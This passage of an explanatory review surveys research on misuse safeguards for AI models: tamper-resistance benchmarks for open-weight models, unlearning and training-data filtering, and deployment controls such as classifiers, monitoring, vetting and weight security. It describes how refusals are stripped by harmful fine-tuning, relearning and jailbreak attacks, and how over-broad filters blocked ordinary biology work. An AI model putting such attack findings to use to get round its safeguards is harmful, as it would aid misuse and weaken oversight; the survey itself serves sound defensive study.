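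The researchers tested only defences that a developer builds in before release. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model can also intervene during that training or repair the model afterwards, but nobody can do this for a downloaded copy.

#### Measuring lost safety and kept usefulness

An automated judge gives each answer to a harmful request a score from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. A set of 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, measures the model's usefulness. An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90 per cent of its original MMLU-Pro score, so a model that started at 50 per cent must still score at least 45 per cent.

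Without this limit, the results would include models that comply with every request but are no longer capable enough to help. Hossain and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro when they maximised harmfulness alone.

TamperBench tried forty configurations for each of the 189 combinations of model and attack, and reported the most harmful one that met the limit. It therefore measures how harmful a model's answers become after a fixed amount of searching, not how much money or skill the attacker needed.

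#### Results for ordinary models

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Models with seven or eight billion weights and no added defence had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models more harmful, with very little loss of usefulness. Greater size gave no protection in a smaller set of tests, where two larger models reached 0.88 and 0.93.

Hossain and colleagues also compared base models, which have had only their initial training, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations. In the Qwen3 family, the further-trained versions were generally less harmful after tampering than the base models. In the Llama 3 family they were more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers, since they refused about as often as the base models. The score combines willingness with the quality of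 the answer, so a more competent model can look less resistant even if its refusals are no easier to remove.

#### Results for defended models

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences added by other researchers. Only TAR and CRL showed even partial improvements. CRL changes how the model represents harmful requests internally.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst-case harmfulness after tampering | MMLU-Pro score before tampering |
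|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | About 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | About 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | About 18% |

TAR reduced the worst case, but the model lost more than half of its usefulness before any attack. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from incorrect answers. The 90 per cent limit applies to each model's own starting score, so the TAR model had to score only about 16 per cent on MMLU-Pro after tampering for the attack to count as successful. The automated judge scores answers on how convincing they are rather than whether they are correct, so a score of 0.76 may overstate how much a person could learn from this model.

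In a separate experiment, the researchers applied each of seven defences to three base or instruction-trained models, producing another 21 defended models. Four defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average harmfulness score after deliberate tampering within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46 per cent to 7–9 per cent, but their average harmfulness after tampering was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

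Several of these methods are designed for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a milder one, with less training and mostly harmless data. They adjusted two of the defences to resist it. Booster then reduced the score after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength version of the attack, every configuration still scored at least 0.82. Some defences can therefore stop a limited attack on a particular model, but there is little evidence that they also work against stronger attacks or on other models.

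TamperBench has mostly covered small models and has tested only defences that make a model refuse harmful requests. Its results do not apply to models that never learned the dangerous material, for example because a developer filtered it out of the training data.

### How dangerous a model is without its protection

The damage from a failed AI safeguard depends on what the model knows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimated this by multiplying two measurements:

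Effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests the model complies with × accuracy on WMDP

They define the safety gap as the increase in this figure when someone removes the model's safeguards. This measure resembles the expected-harm score that Jin and colleagues used for hosted models, but it compares the same model before and after tampering.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with between one billion and 405 billion weights. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests about biology, while the altered versions complied with up to 95 per cent. The alterations hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, which suggests that the developers' protections had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55 per cent for the smallest model to about 85 per cent for the largest.

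Suppose compliance rises from 5 to 95 per cent in both models. The safety gap is then 0.90 × 0.55, or about 0.50, for the small model and 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.77, for the large one. With their protections intact, the two models would score 0.03 and 0.04, so a developer who tested only the intact versions would see almost no difference. In tests, the gap also widened with size in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family.

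The product is a rough estimate. A model with no relevant knowledge that complied 95 per cent of the time would score about 0.24, because guessing gets a quarter of the multiple-choice answers right. The two measurements also use different questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that models may be worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in WMDP, in which case the product would overstate the danger. The product also doesn't measure the effort needed to remove the protection.

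### OpenAI's worst-case assessment of gpt-oss

Someone with enough money could remove an open-weight model's refusals and also try to make it better at dangerous tasks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss-120b. They wanted to know how capable an adversary could make the model in biology and cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would give people abilities that existing models did not.

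The researchers assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this adversary, they produced a version of the model that almost never refused and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further to maximise its performance in each of the two fields.

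The comparison models were OpenAI's hosted model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's internal biology tests. It answered written questions very well but fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The altered model was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss.

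The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. On simulated networks, every model tested failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The assessment measures the capability left after the protection has failed and gives almost no evidence of how well the protection resists tampering. It is unusually useful for a release decision because its conclusion does not depend on the disputed claim that the refusals will last. But Wallace and colleagues may not have found the model's maximum capability. They used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not try to restore biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original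 training data.

The comparison with other open-weight models has the opposite bias. The researchers did not fine-tune those models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an adversary could do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

A more general problem with judging a release by how much it adds is that small increases accumulate. If ten successive models each improve on the best existing one by two points, no single release looks like a large increase, but together they add twenty points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk. Their baselines also date from mid-2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete a long simulated network attack, so the poor cybersecurity results for gpt-oss do not indicate how later open-weight models will perform.

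### How few developers report such tests

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. As of October 2025, only OpenAI had reported tampering tests before release, and none of the ten organisations had mentioned tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues point out that some developers may have used such training without documenting it, but outsiders then have no way to check the results.

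A developer that tests only the intact model also has an incentive to add superficial protections that do well in its own tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating worst-case tests under harmful fine-tuning as a necessary step before release, because people will use many modified versions of the model as well as the published one.

Even developers that run these tests have little evidence about real attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world effectiveness of protections for open-weight models as a key evidence gap.

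### What "resistant" can mean

Qi and colleagues compare tamper resistance with the certification of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer knows which attacker, tools and time the rating covers, and can decide whether that is enough. A developer that only calls a model "tamper-resistant" doesn't tell its users any of this.

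An attacker's tools are especially hard to specify for AI models. Most researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning, but people can alter a model in many other ways. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* describes tests of two simpler methods on models with defences meant to survive fine-tuning. These methods raised the attack success rate from under 10 per cent to between 16 and 97 per cent.

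A set of tampering tests, like a nuclear success set, covers only the possibilities that somebody has listed. Nobody has a complete list of the useful ways to change billions of weights, so a model that passes every known test may still be vulnerable to other attacks. A developer could make the results more informative by reporting which attacks it tried, how many times, with what budget, and how much of the model's usefulness survived.

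For open-weight models, a time limit like the safe's 15 minutes becomes mostly a spending limit. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that one published test with 10,000 fine-tuning steps cost about $200, or two cents a step, so 500 steps would cost $10. If the price per step rose in proportion to model size, the same attack on a model a hundred times larger would cost $1,000, still a tiny fraction of the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed. According to the post, there was no known rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes as models grow.

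An attacker also needs suitable training data, which may be harder to obtain than computing power. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this is. Wallace and colleagues thought that preparing some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Counting only training steps omits the work of obtaining and preparing data.

Model safeguards also differ from safes in that someone who removes them can publish the altered model for everyone else to download, whereas a burglar who opens one safe has not opened any others. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A barrier that would stop most users therefore does little to prevent misuse if one capable person gets past it and shares the result.

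A safeguard that fails against deliberate attacks may still prevent accidents. Many people who fine-tune a model want a better assistant for some ordinary job and do not intend to weaken its refusals. In TamperBench, CRL reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, though it made almost no difference against deliberate attacks. Qi and colleagues consider protection against such weaker threats worthwhile if developers say clearly which threat they tested.

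## Removing or withholding dangerous capabilities

The defences that TamperBench tested leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to stop people from using it. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge, and data filtering aims to keep the model from learning it. All of these methods may produce equally useless answers to a dangerous question, but someone who holds the weights can get useful answers much more easily if the knowledge is still there.

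### Refusing, suppressing and never learning

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on dangerous requests paired with refusals. Tests by Dombrowski and colleagues suggested that this leaves the model's knowledge almost intact.

Unlearning also starts from a trained model. The developer chooses one set of texts on the unwanted subject and another on subjects worth keeping, then adjusts the weights so that the model gets worse at the unwanted subject and stays about as good at the others. In a common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the developer pushes the model's internal response to the unwanted text towards a random pattern. Circuit breaking is similar, but it steers the response away from its original pattern.

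Developers can filter documents about a dangerous subject out of the training data, but the model may still learn part of the subject from the text that remains.

A model's answers are poor evidence of whether a capability has been removed or only withheld, since the model can answer wrongly in either case. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and used their internal activity to estimate which option they recognised as correct. The method comes from a forensic technique in which examiners show a suspect a true detail of the crime among plausible false ones and look for a stronger reaction to it. When eight models were instructed to answer wrongly, the method still identified the right answer with 70 to 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 28 to 40 per cent for questions the models did not know. Recognition also stayed high in a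 circuit-broken model, but after unlearning with RMU it fell to the level of an unknown question.

The test can therefore distinguish a model that will not answer from one that currently cannot. It doesn't distinguish a model that has unlearned something from one that never learned it, because Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning may restore some unlearned knowledge. A model trained to evade the test can also defeat it.

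Retraining gives better evidence on that point. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test from a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger, in which researchers suppress two groups of facts in a model, then reteach only one. If the groups are independent and the model also recovers the second, it must have retained those facts, because nobody retaught them. Recovery rates for leading unlearning methods were above 88 per cent.

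Newer methods have only partly improved on this. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that made suppressed knowledge return more slowly than older methods did, though it still fell short of retraining a model without the data. *BLADE* (2026) reports that retraining the model on the forgotten material also weakens its method. Both papers tested relearning with facts about invented authors, which are much simpler than a technical skill. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), the most comprehensive tests of unlearning under attack found it no more robust than ordinary safety fine-tuning, because both mainly hide knowledge rather than remove it.

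Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Ignorance* that the ideal comparison would be a model that had never seen the subject. They considered training one too expensive, so they used the invented authors as a stand-in for an unknown subject. In all ten models they tested, internal responses followed a more consistent pattern for questions about Harry Potter than for questions about the invented authors. After unlearning, measures of this consistency were related to how easily people could recover the knowledge, but the direction depended on the attack. Developers therefore can't yet rely on these measures to tell whether unlearning will last.

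### The Deep Ignorance study

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues compared several language models they had trained from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models all had the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights.

The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which the researchers had used an AI model to compile from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92 per cent of the searched documents passed and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 documents checked the rest and rejected those with a high enough probability of being unsafe. Because the classifier checked so few documents, it needed only an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

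The researchers tried two filters. The strong filter removed every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase. The weak filter was the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one, where it removed 5.0 per cent. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), so the filtered models saw some text more than once.

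For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on unfiltered data and made two protected versions of it. One used circuit breaking, and the other combined circuit breaking with extra training that deliberately disturbed the model's internal activity. They left out TAR, which they considered compute-intensive and delicate.

"Deep Ignorance" measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so the paper dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side, and models trained on filtered data scored at about chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, circuit breaking lowered the score further than filtering did, so neither method was clearly better before anyone tampered with the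 models.

Tampering made the difference much larger. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the circuit-breaking versions withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as expected if the circuit-breaking models still had the knowledge and the filtered models had never acquired it.

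The researchers saw no loss of general ability on tests of other academic subjects, common sense and reading. However, the models were not strong even without filtering. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50 per cent on the original WMDP biology questions, and used the rest of its computing budget for filtering experiments.

#### The limits its authors found

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, and adding it to filtering also helped against several other attacks. No combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage.

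The team also added false information about the subject to the training data, hoping to keep the models ignorant of it for longer. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false text familiarised them with biological concepts.

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. This would explain why others' experiments with filtering were less successful than theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

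They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. They think the need for suitable text might be the larger obstacle, noting that the WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of reversing the protection at less than $100 for someone who already has the text.

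### Later tests of filtering

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared removing whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens within a document. At the largest size, the document-filtered model was as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

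Filtering was less effective against fine-tuning. The largest document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as an RMU model to match the unfiltered one, though filtering out individual tokens raised this to 13 times. Other teams' results also vary widely. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a model with 254 million weights and needed 85 to 92 million tokens to undo filtering and 13 million to undo RMU. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about a billion weights and needed only 0.1 million tokens to undo the filtering.

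The last figure is about one three-thousandth of the amount in the Deep Ignorance tests. The studies measured different outcomes, which may account for much of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers to difficult questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the text of medical articles, which a model may improve at just by picking up the vocabulary and style. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, but even these do not consistently favor filtering whole documents.

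Glarou and Jaggi also tried to strengthen the protection by periodically adjusting the weights during training to make the model worse at predicting some of the documents they had filtered out. Undoing this took 2.1 million tokens, about twenty times as many as undoing filtering alone, but that is still a small amount. After longer fine-tuning, the model did no worse on medical questions than one with token filtering.

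#### Larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further the filtered version fell behind the unfiltered one on the removed subjects, with little change on other subjects. Larger filtered models also resisted fine-tuning better, but the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same half a million tokens, an amount that shrank relative to the original training data as model size increased.

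Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, found the same trend in models that process protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. Filtering had a greater effect on the larger models and barely affected performance on other proteins. Undoing it also cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest.

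These text models are no larger than those in the Deep Ignorance study and far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The closest thing to a full-scale test is OpenAI's gpt-oss, and according to Casper and colleagues, the company's researchers found that filtering had been ineffective. It is hard to know why because developers seldom report how much data they removed or how. Some developers have not yet tried filtering for specific dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal data, but leaves filters for individual harms to future training.

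#### A challenge to the explanation

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the explanation for the Deep Ignorance result. Using the original models, they showed that filtering's apparent advantage under fine-tuning could vanish or reverse without any change in what the models knew or how they answered. They also proved mathematically that a model can contain no information about a set of answers and still learn them in a single training step. Removing knowledge from a model therefore does not necessarily slow its learning.

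The proof is a good reason not to treat filtering as a guarantee. The experiment is weaker evidence because it trained each model in three runs of 293 updates each, compared with 10,000 steps in the original study. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance, but their runs are too short to show what happens over thousands of steps.

### Overlap with useful knowledge

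Some of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine is also useful for making a weapon, so removing a model's ability to help with weapons may also weaken its ability to help with vaccines. Rathi and Radford measured this kind of side effect in small models. Filtering out medical tokens slightly lowered the models' scores in biology, the nearest subject, and had no effect on other sciences. Imprecise filters add to the problem by removing harmless material. Shilov and colleagues report that when the Deep Ignorance classifier is set to catch 98 per cent of the dangerous documents, 56 of every 100 documents it flags are harmless.

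One response is to concentrate what a model learns about a dangerous subject in a part that the developer can remove. Roland and colleagues gave their models a small extra module for each sensitive subject and directed most of the learning about that subject into it. Removing a module had about the same effect as filtering, and a single training run could produce versions for different users. Removal also worked better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. With half the labels missing, a filtered model was as good at the unwanted subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 per cent of its training, while a model with its modules removed was only as good as one that had completed 60 per cent.

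Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate skills that overlap heavily. Casper and colleagues give attacking and defending computer systems as an unresolved example. The module experiments treated cybersecurity as one subject, so they do not show whether a developer could keep only the defensive skills. There is evidence that the loss of useful skills can be small in biology and medicine, but for cybersecurity both the objection and the reply are still conjecture.

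Another worry about filtering is that a model has to understand a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford gave filtered and unfiltered models the same training in refusing medical questions. The model with token filtering refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions, which is evidence against the worry. The worry has some support for document filtering, because that model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

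### Inferring what was withheld

A capable model might work out the missing knowledge from what it still has. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested this with 20 well-known computer algorithms. They used unlearning to suppress one algorithm at a time in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights, then set programming problems that called for it. Without hints, the models between them recovered 11 of the algorithms, but none of the six hardest. With step-by-step hints, two of the models each recovered all 20 at least once. Unlearning is incomplete, so the models may have remembered some of the algorithms rather than reinvented them.

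*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) found that models about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, could not work out the concept of zero from arithmetic that left it out. They improved greatly after only tens or hundreds of examples.

Dangerous material that filters miss is therefore a more immediate concern than a model working out the knowledge by reasoning alone. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short phrases in English documents. Models can also learn from related material. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, models trained without any viral proteins still improved on one viral-protein task as they grew, about 36 per cent as much as models trained on unfiltered data.

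Nobody has shown how far a leading model could get. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering could become less effective again in very large models, which could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. The algorithm tests may also be a poor guide to biology, because a model can in principle derive an algorithm by reasoning and check it by running the code, while many facts about living things come only from experiments.

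### Supplying the knowledge from outside

The objection with the most direct evidence is that a user can give the model the missing information or let it search for it. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed in their own test with abstracts that filtering does not prevent this. They reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model probably adds little.

Their test neither supports nor refutes that reply. They designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the results showed only that the filtered models could find answers in a text they were given. A novice might want a model to explain a difficult source, combine several sources or find a mistake in a plan. To find out whether a filtered model helps with those tasks, researchers would have to compare people who have only the sources with people who also have the model.

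The same weakness can be useful for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could run a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. The protection would then depend on how well the provider decides whom to trust.

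## Controls on access to deployed models

A provider that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can decide who uses the model, check requests and answers, keep records and close accounts. None of these controls works on a copy of the weights held elsewhere, so a provider that relies on them also has to prevent theft of the weights.

| Control | What it can do | What it costs legitimate users |
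|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and vetting | Keep some people out, and make it harder for a banned user to return | Paperwork, waiting, and exclusion for people who do not qualify |
| Filters on requests and answers | Block a dangerous exchange as it happens | Refusals or weaker answers to harmless questions |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse spread over many requests | Less privacy |
| Account suspension | Interrupt an attempt and delay the next one | Loss of service after a false alarm |
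| Security for the weights | Prevent or delay theft | Little directly, but it can slow the developer's own work |

### Deciding which models need protection

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to preventing misuse. The developer first identifies how someone could plausibly use a model to cause severe harm and sets a threshold for the capabilities this would take. It then tests the model without protections. If the model falls below the threshold, no protections are needed, because it could not help an attacker enough. Otherwise, the developer adds several layers of protection: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring, restrictions on who may use it, and security for its weights.

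A red team, a group that attacks the system with the developer's permission, then tests whether those layers are sufficient. Real attackers may put in far more effort than the red team, so Shah and colleagues suggest compensating by giving the team advantages, such as full knowledge of the protections or a version with looser settings. They also want the red team to be separate from the people who built the protections, since a single group could overlook the same weakness in both building and testing.

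If the first test underestimates the model, the developer never adds the layers and the red team has nothing to attack. Anthropic's practice in 2026 reduces this danger somewhat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached only CB-1.

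Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, places that model in the same category. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic nevertheless released it with the expanded biological protections introduced for Fable 5, which cover much ordinary research as well as requests about weapons. A mistaken judgment about CB-2 would therefore do less damage than at a company that adds such protections only after a model reaches CB-2.

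Developers can apply the same reasoning to cheaper models as those models improve. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet model to launch with cybersecurity filters like those on the company's most capable models, because its cybersecurity abilities now matched those of the larger Opus 5.

### Filters and false alarms

Most filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the exchange and estimate whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the filters the company introduced in June 2026. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the service tells the user. This is better than a refusal for someone with a harmless question.

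Before the launch, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model respond as though it had no protections. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single requests about cyber attacks, and it complied with none of them. These results suggest that general methods are hard to find, but an attacker may need help with only a few questions. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It hopes to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect attackers before they use one widely, so its filters are partly a way to gain time for monitoring.

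Anthropic reported that the filters intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure includes sessions that the filters were right to interrupt, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It is also an average across all users, most of whom were asking about unrelated subjects. If one session in fifty concerned biology and the filter intercepted all of them, the overall figure would be only 2 per cent, but biologists could not use the model for their work. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it launched the model with a filter nearly this broad, which blocked almost all biology questions. Its reason was that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

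By August 2026 Anthropic had rewritten the filter's rules, retrained it, and cut its interventions in biology by about 85 per cent. The filter let through most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. But it still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use Fable 5 for much of their research.

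Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a similar improvement in cybersecurity, with about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session in the company's programming tool. Some of that reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let everyone use the model to find software flaws, though not to write programs that exploit them. A filter with less to block will interrupt fewer people even if it is no better at distinguishing criminals from security engineers.

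Neither announcement gives the share of dangerous requests that the new filters miss, although Anthropic checked that the biology filter still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. Without that share, a fall in false alarms is hard to judge, because a developer can always reduce false alarms by blocking less.

Outside testers have begun to measure both kinds of error. SecureBio, the non-profit that helped to test gpt-oss, has a set of 542 biology prompts written by specialists. Some cover topics that it thinks no public model should help with, some cover research that should be open to verified scientists, and the rest are harmless or close to the boundary. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models from ten developers in October and early November 2026. Most results were stable, but the share of harmless prompts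 that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals than the test did, since it includes harmless questions that lie close to dangerous ones. The rise also shows that the figures in a system card can quickly go out of date, because a provider can change its filters at any time without releasing a new model.

### Monitoring and account suspension

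Some misuse is visible only across many exchanges that each look harmless. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It said it would use the data only for safety purposes, such as detecting attacks spread over many requests, and would log every time an employee viewed it.

Businesses that handle confidential information had reason to object to Anthropic retaining their data. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the records on cloud servers controlled by the customer, whose staff do any human review by default. The company developed it with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in stages from autumn 2026. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use the model with no data retained, so for a time Anthropic gave up some of the records it had wanted in June.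 Review by the customer should work well against a rogue employee, but it would be much less useful if the organisation itself were misusing the model.

Because misuse is rare, even an accurate monitor will also raise mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, one biology conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of these attempts but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag about ten serious attempts and 10,000 harmless conversations. A provider that suspended every flagged account would suspend about a thousand innocent users for each guilty one.

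*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that responds to suspicious requests in stages. It temporarily suspends a user who makes them repeatedly, then warns the user, and bans the account if the requests continue. A person reviews the worst cases before the developer reports anyone to the authorities.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This is evidence that a provider can detect users with real expertise, but the detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many similar users the company missed.

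Banning a user achieves little if they can open another account the same day. Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. How long a ban delays someone therefore depends largely on how carefully the provider checks users' identities.

### Identity checks and vetted access

Identity checks also let a provider give different people different versions of a service. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for example, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict filters for cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with some of those filters relaxed. Anthropic relaxes filters by field, so a life scientist in its verification programme gets filters suited to professional biology research, but the other protections stay in place.

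This eases the burden of the strict filters on the people they affect most, but only if those people are accepted. In June 2026 Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. In September access to its successor was still limited to some US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the US government to add others. By November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic had expanded its two verification programmes, and organisations doing beneficial work in either field could apply. Researchers outside recognised institutions may still struggle to qualify.

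Vetting can establish people's identities and employers more easily than their intentions. The scientists whom Anthropic blocked show that professional knowledge does not guarantee good intentions. There seem to be no published figures on how often vetting programmes turn away legitimate applicants or admit someone who later misuses the model.

### Protecting the weights

Shah and colleagues treat security for the weights as a separate line of defence. They aim, among other things, to reduce the number of people who can access the weights on their own. This is difficult in a laboratory where many researchers train and test models every day. They propose building interfaces that let researchers do ordinary work without direct access to the weights, and then concentrating on securing those interfaces. They acknowledge that such measures are often costly and can interfere with beneficial uses.

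There is much less evidence about protections against the theft of model weights than about filters. A developer can hire people to attack a filter and count the hours they need, but thefts of weights are rare or secret, and companies have good reason not to publish the details of their security. There seem to be no public estimates of the chance that a leading model's weights will be stolen, or of how much any particular measure reduces that chance.

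An outsider can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. The new model may have no protections, and the original provider has no control over it. Fable 5's classifiers screen for large-scale distillation attempts as well as dangerous requests, and Anthropic has made further changes to its service that will disrupt a small number of customers' software.

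### From red-team results to an estimate of risk

Suppose a red team needs 40 hours to get a useful answer from a protected model. Shah and colleagues accept that such a figure measures how hard the dangerous capability is to reach, and that more research is needed to relate it to the overall risk. The UK AI Security Institute, which has worked on this problem, defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers of advanced models use to prevent users from obtaining harmful information or actions.

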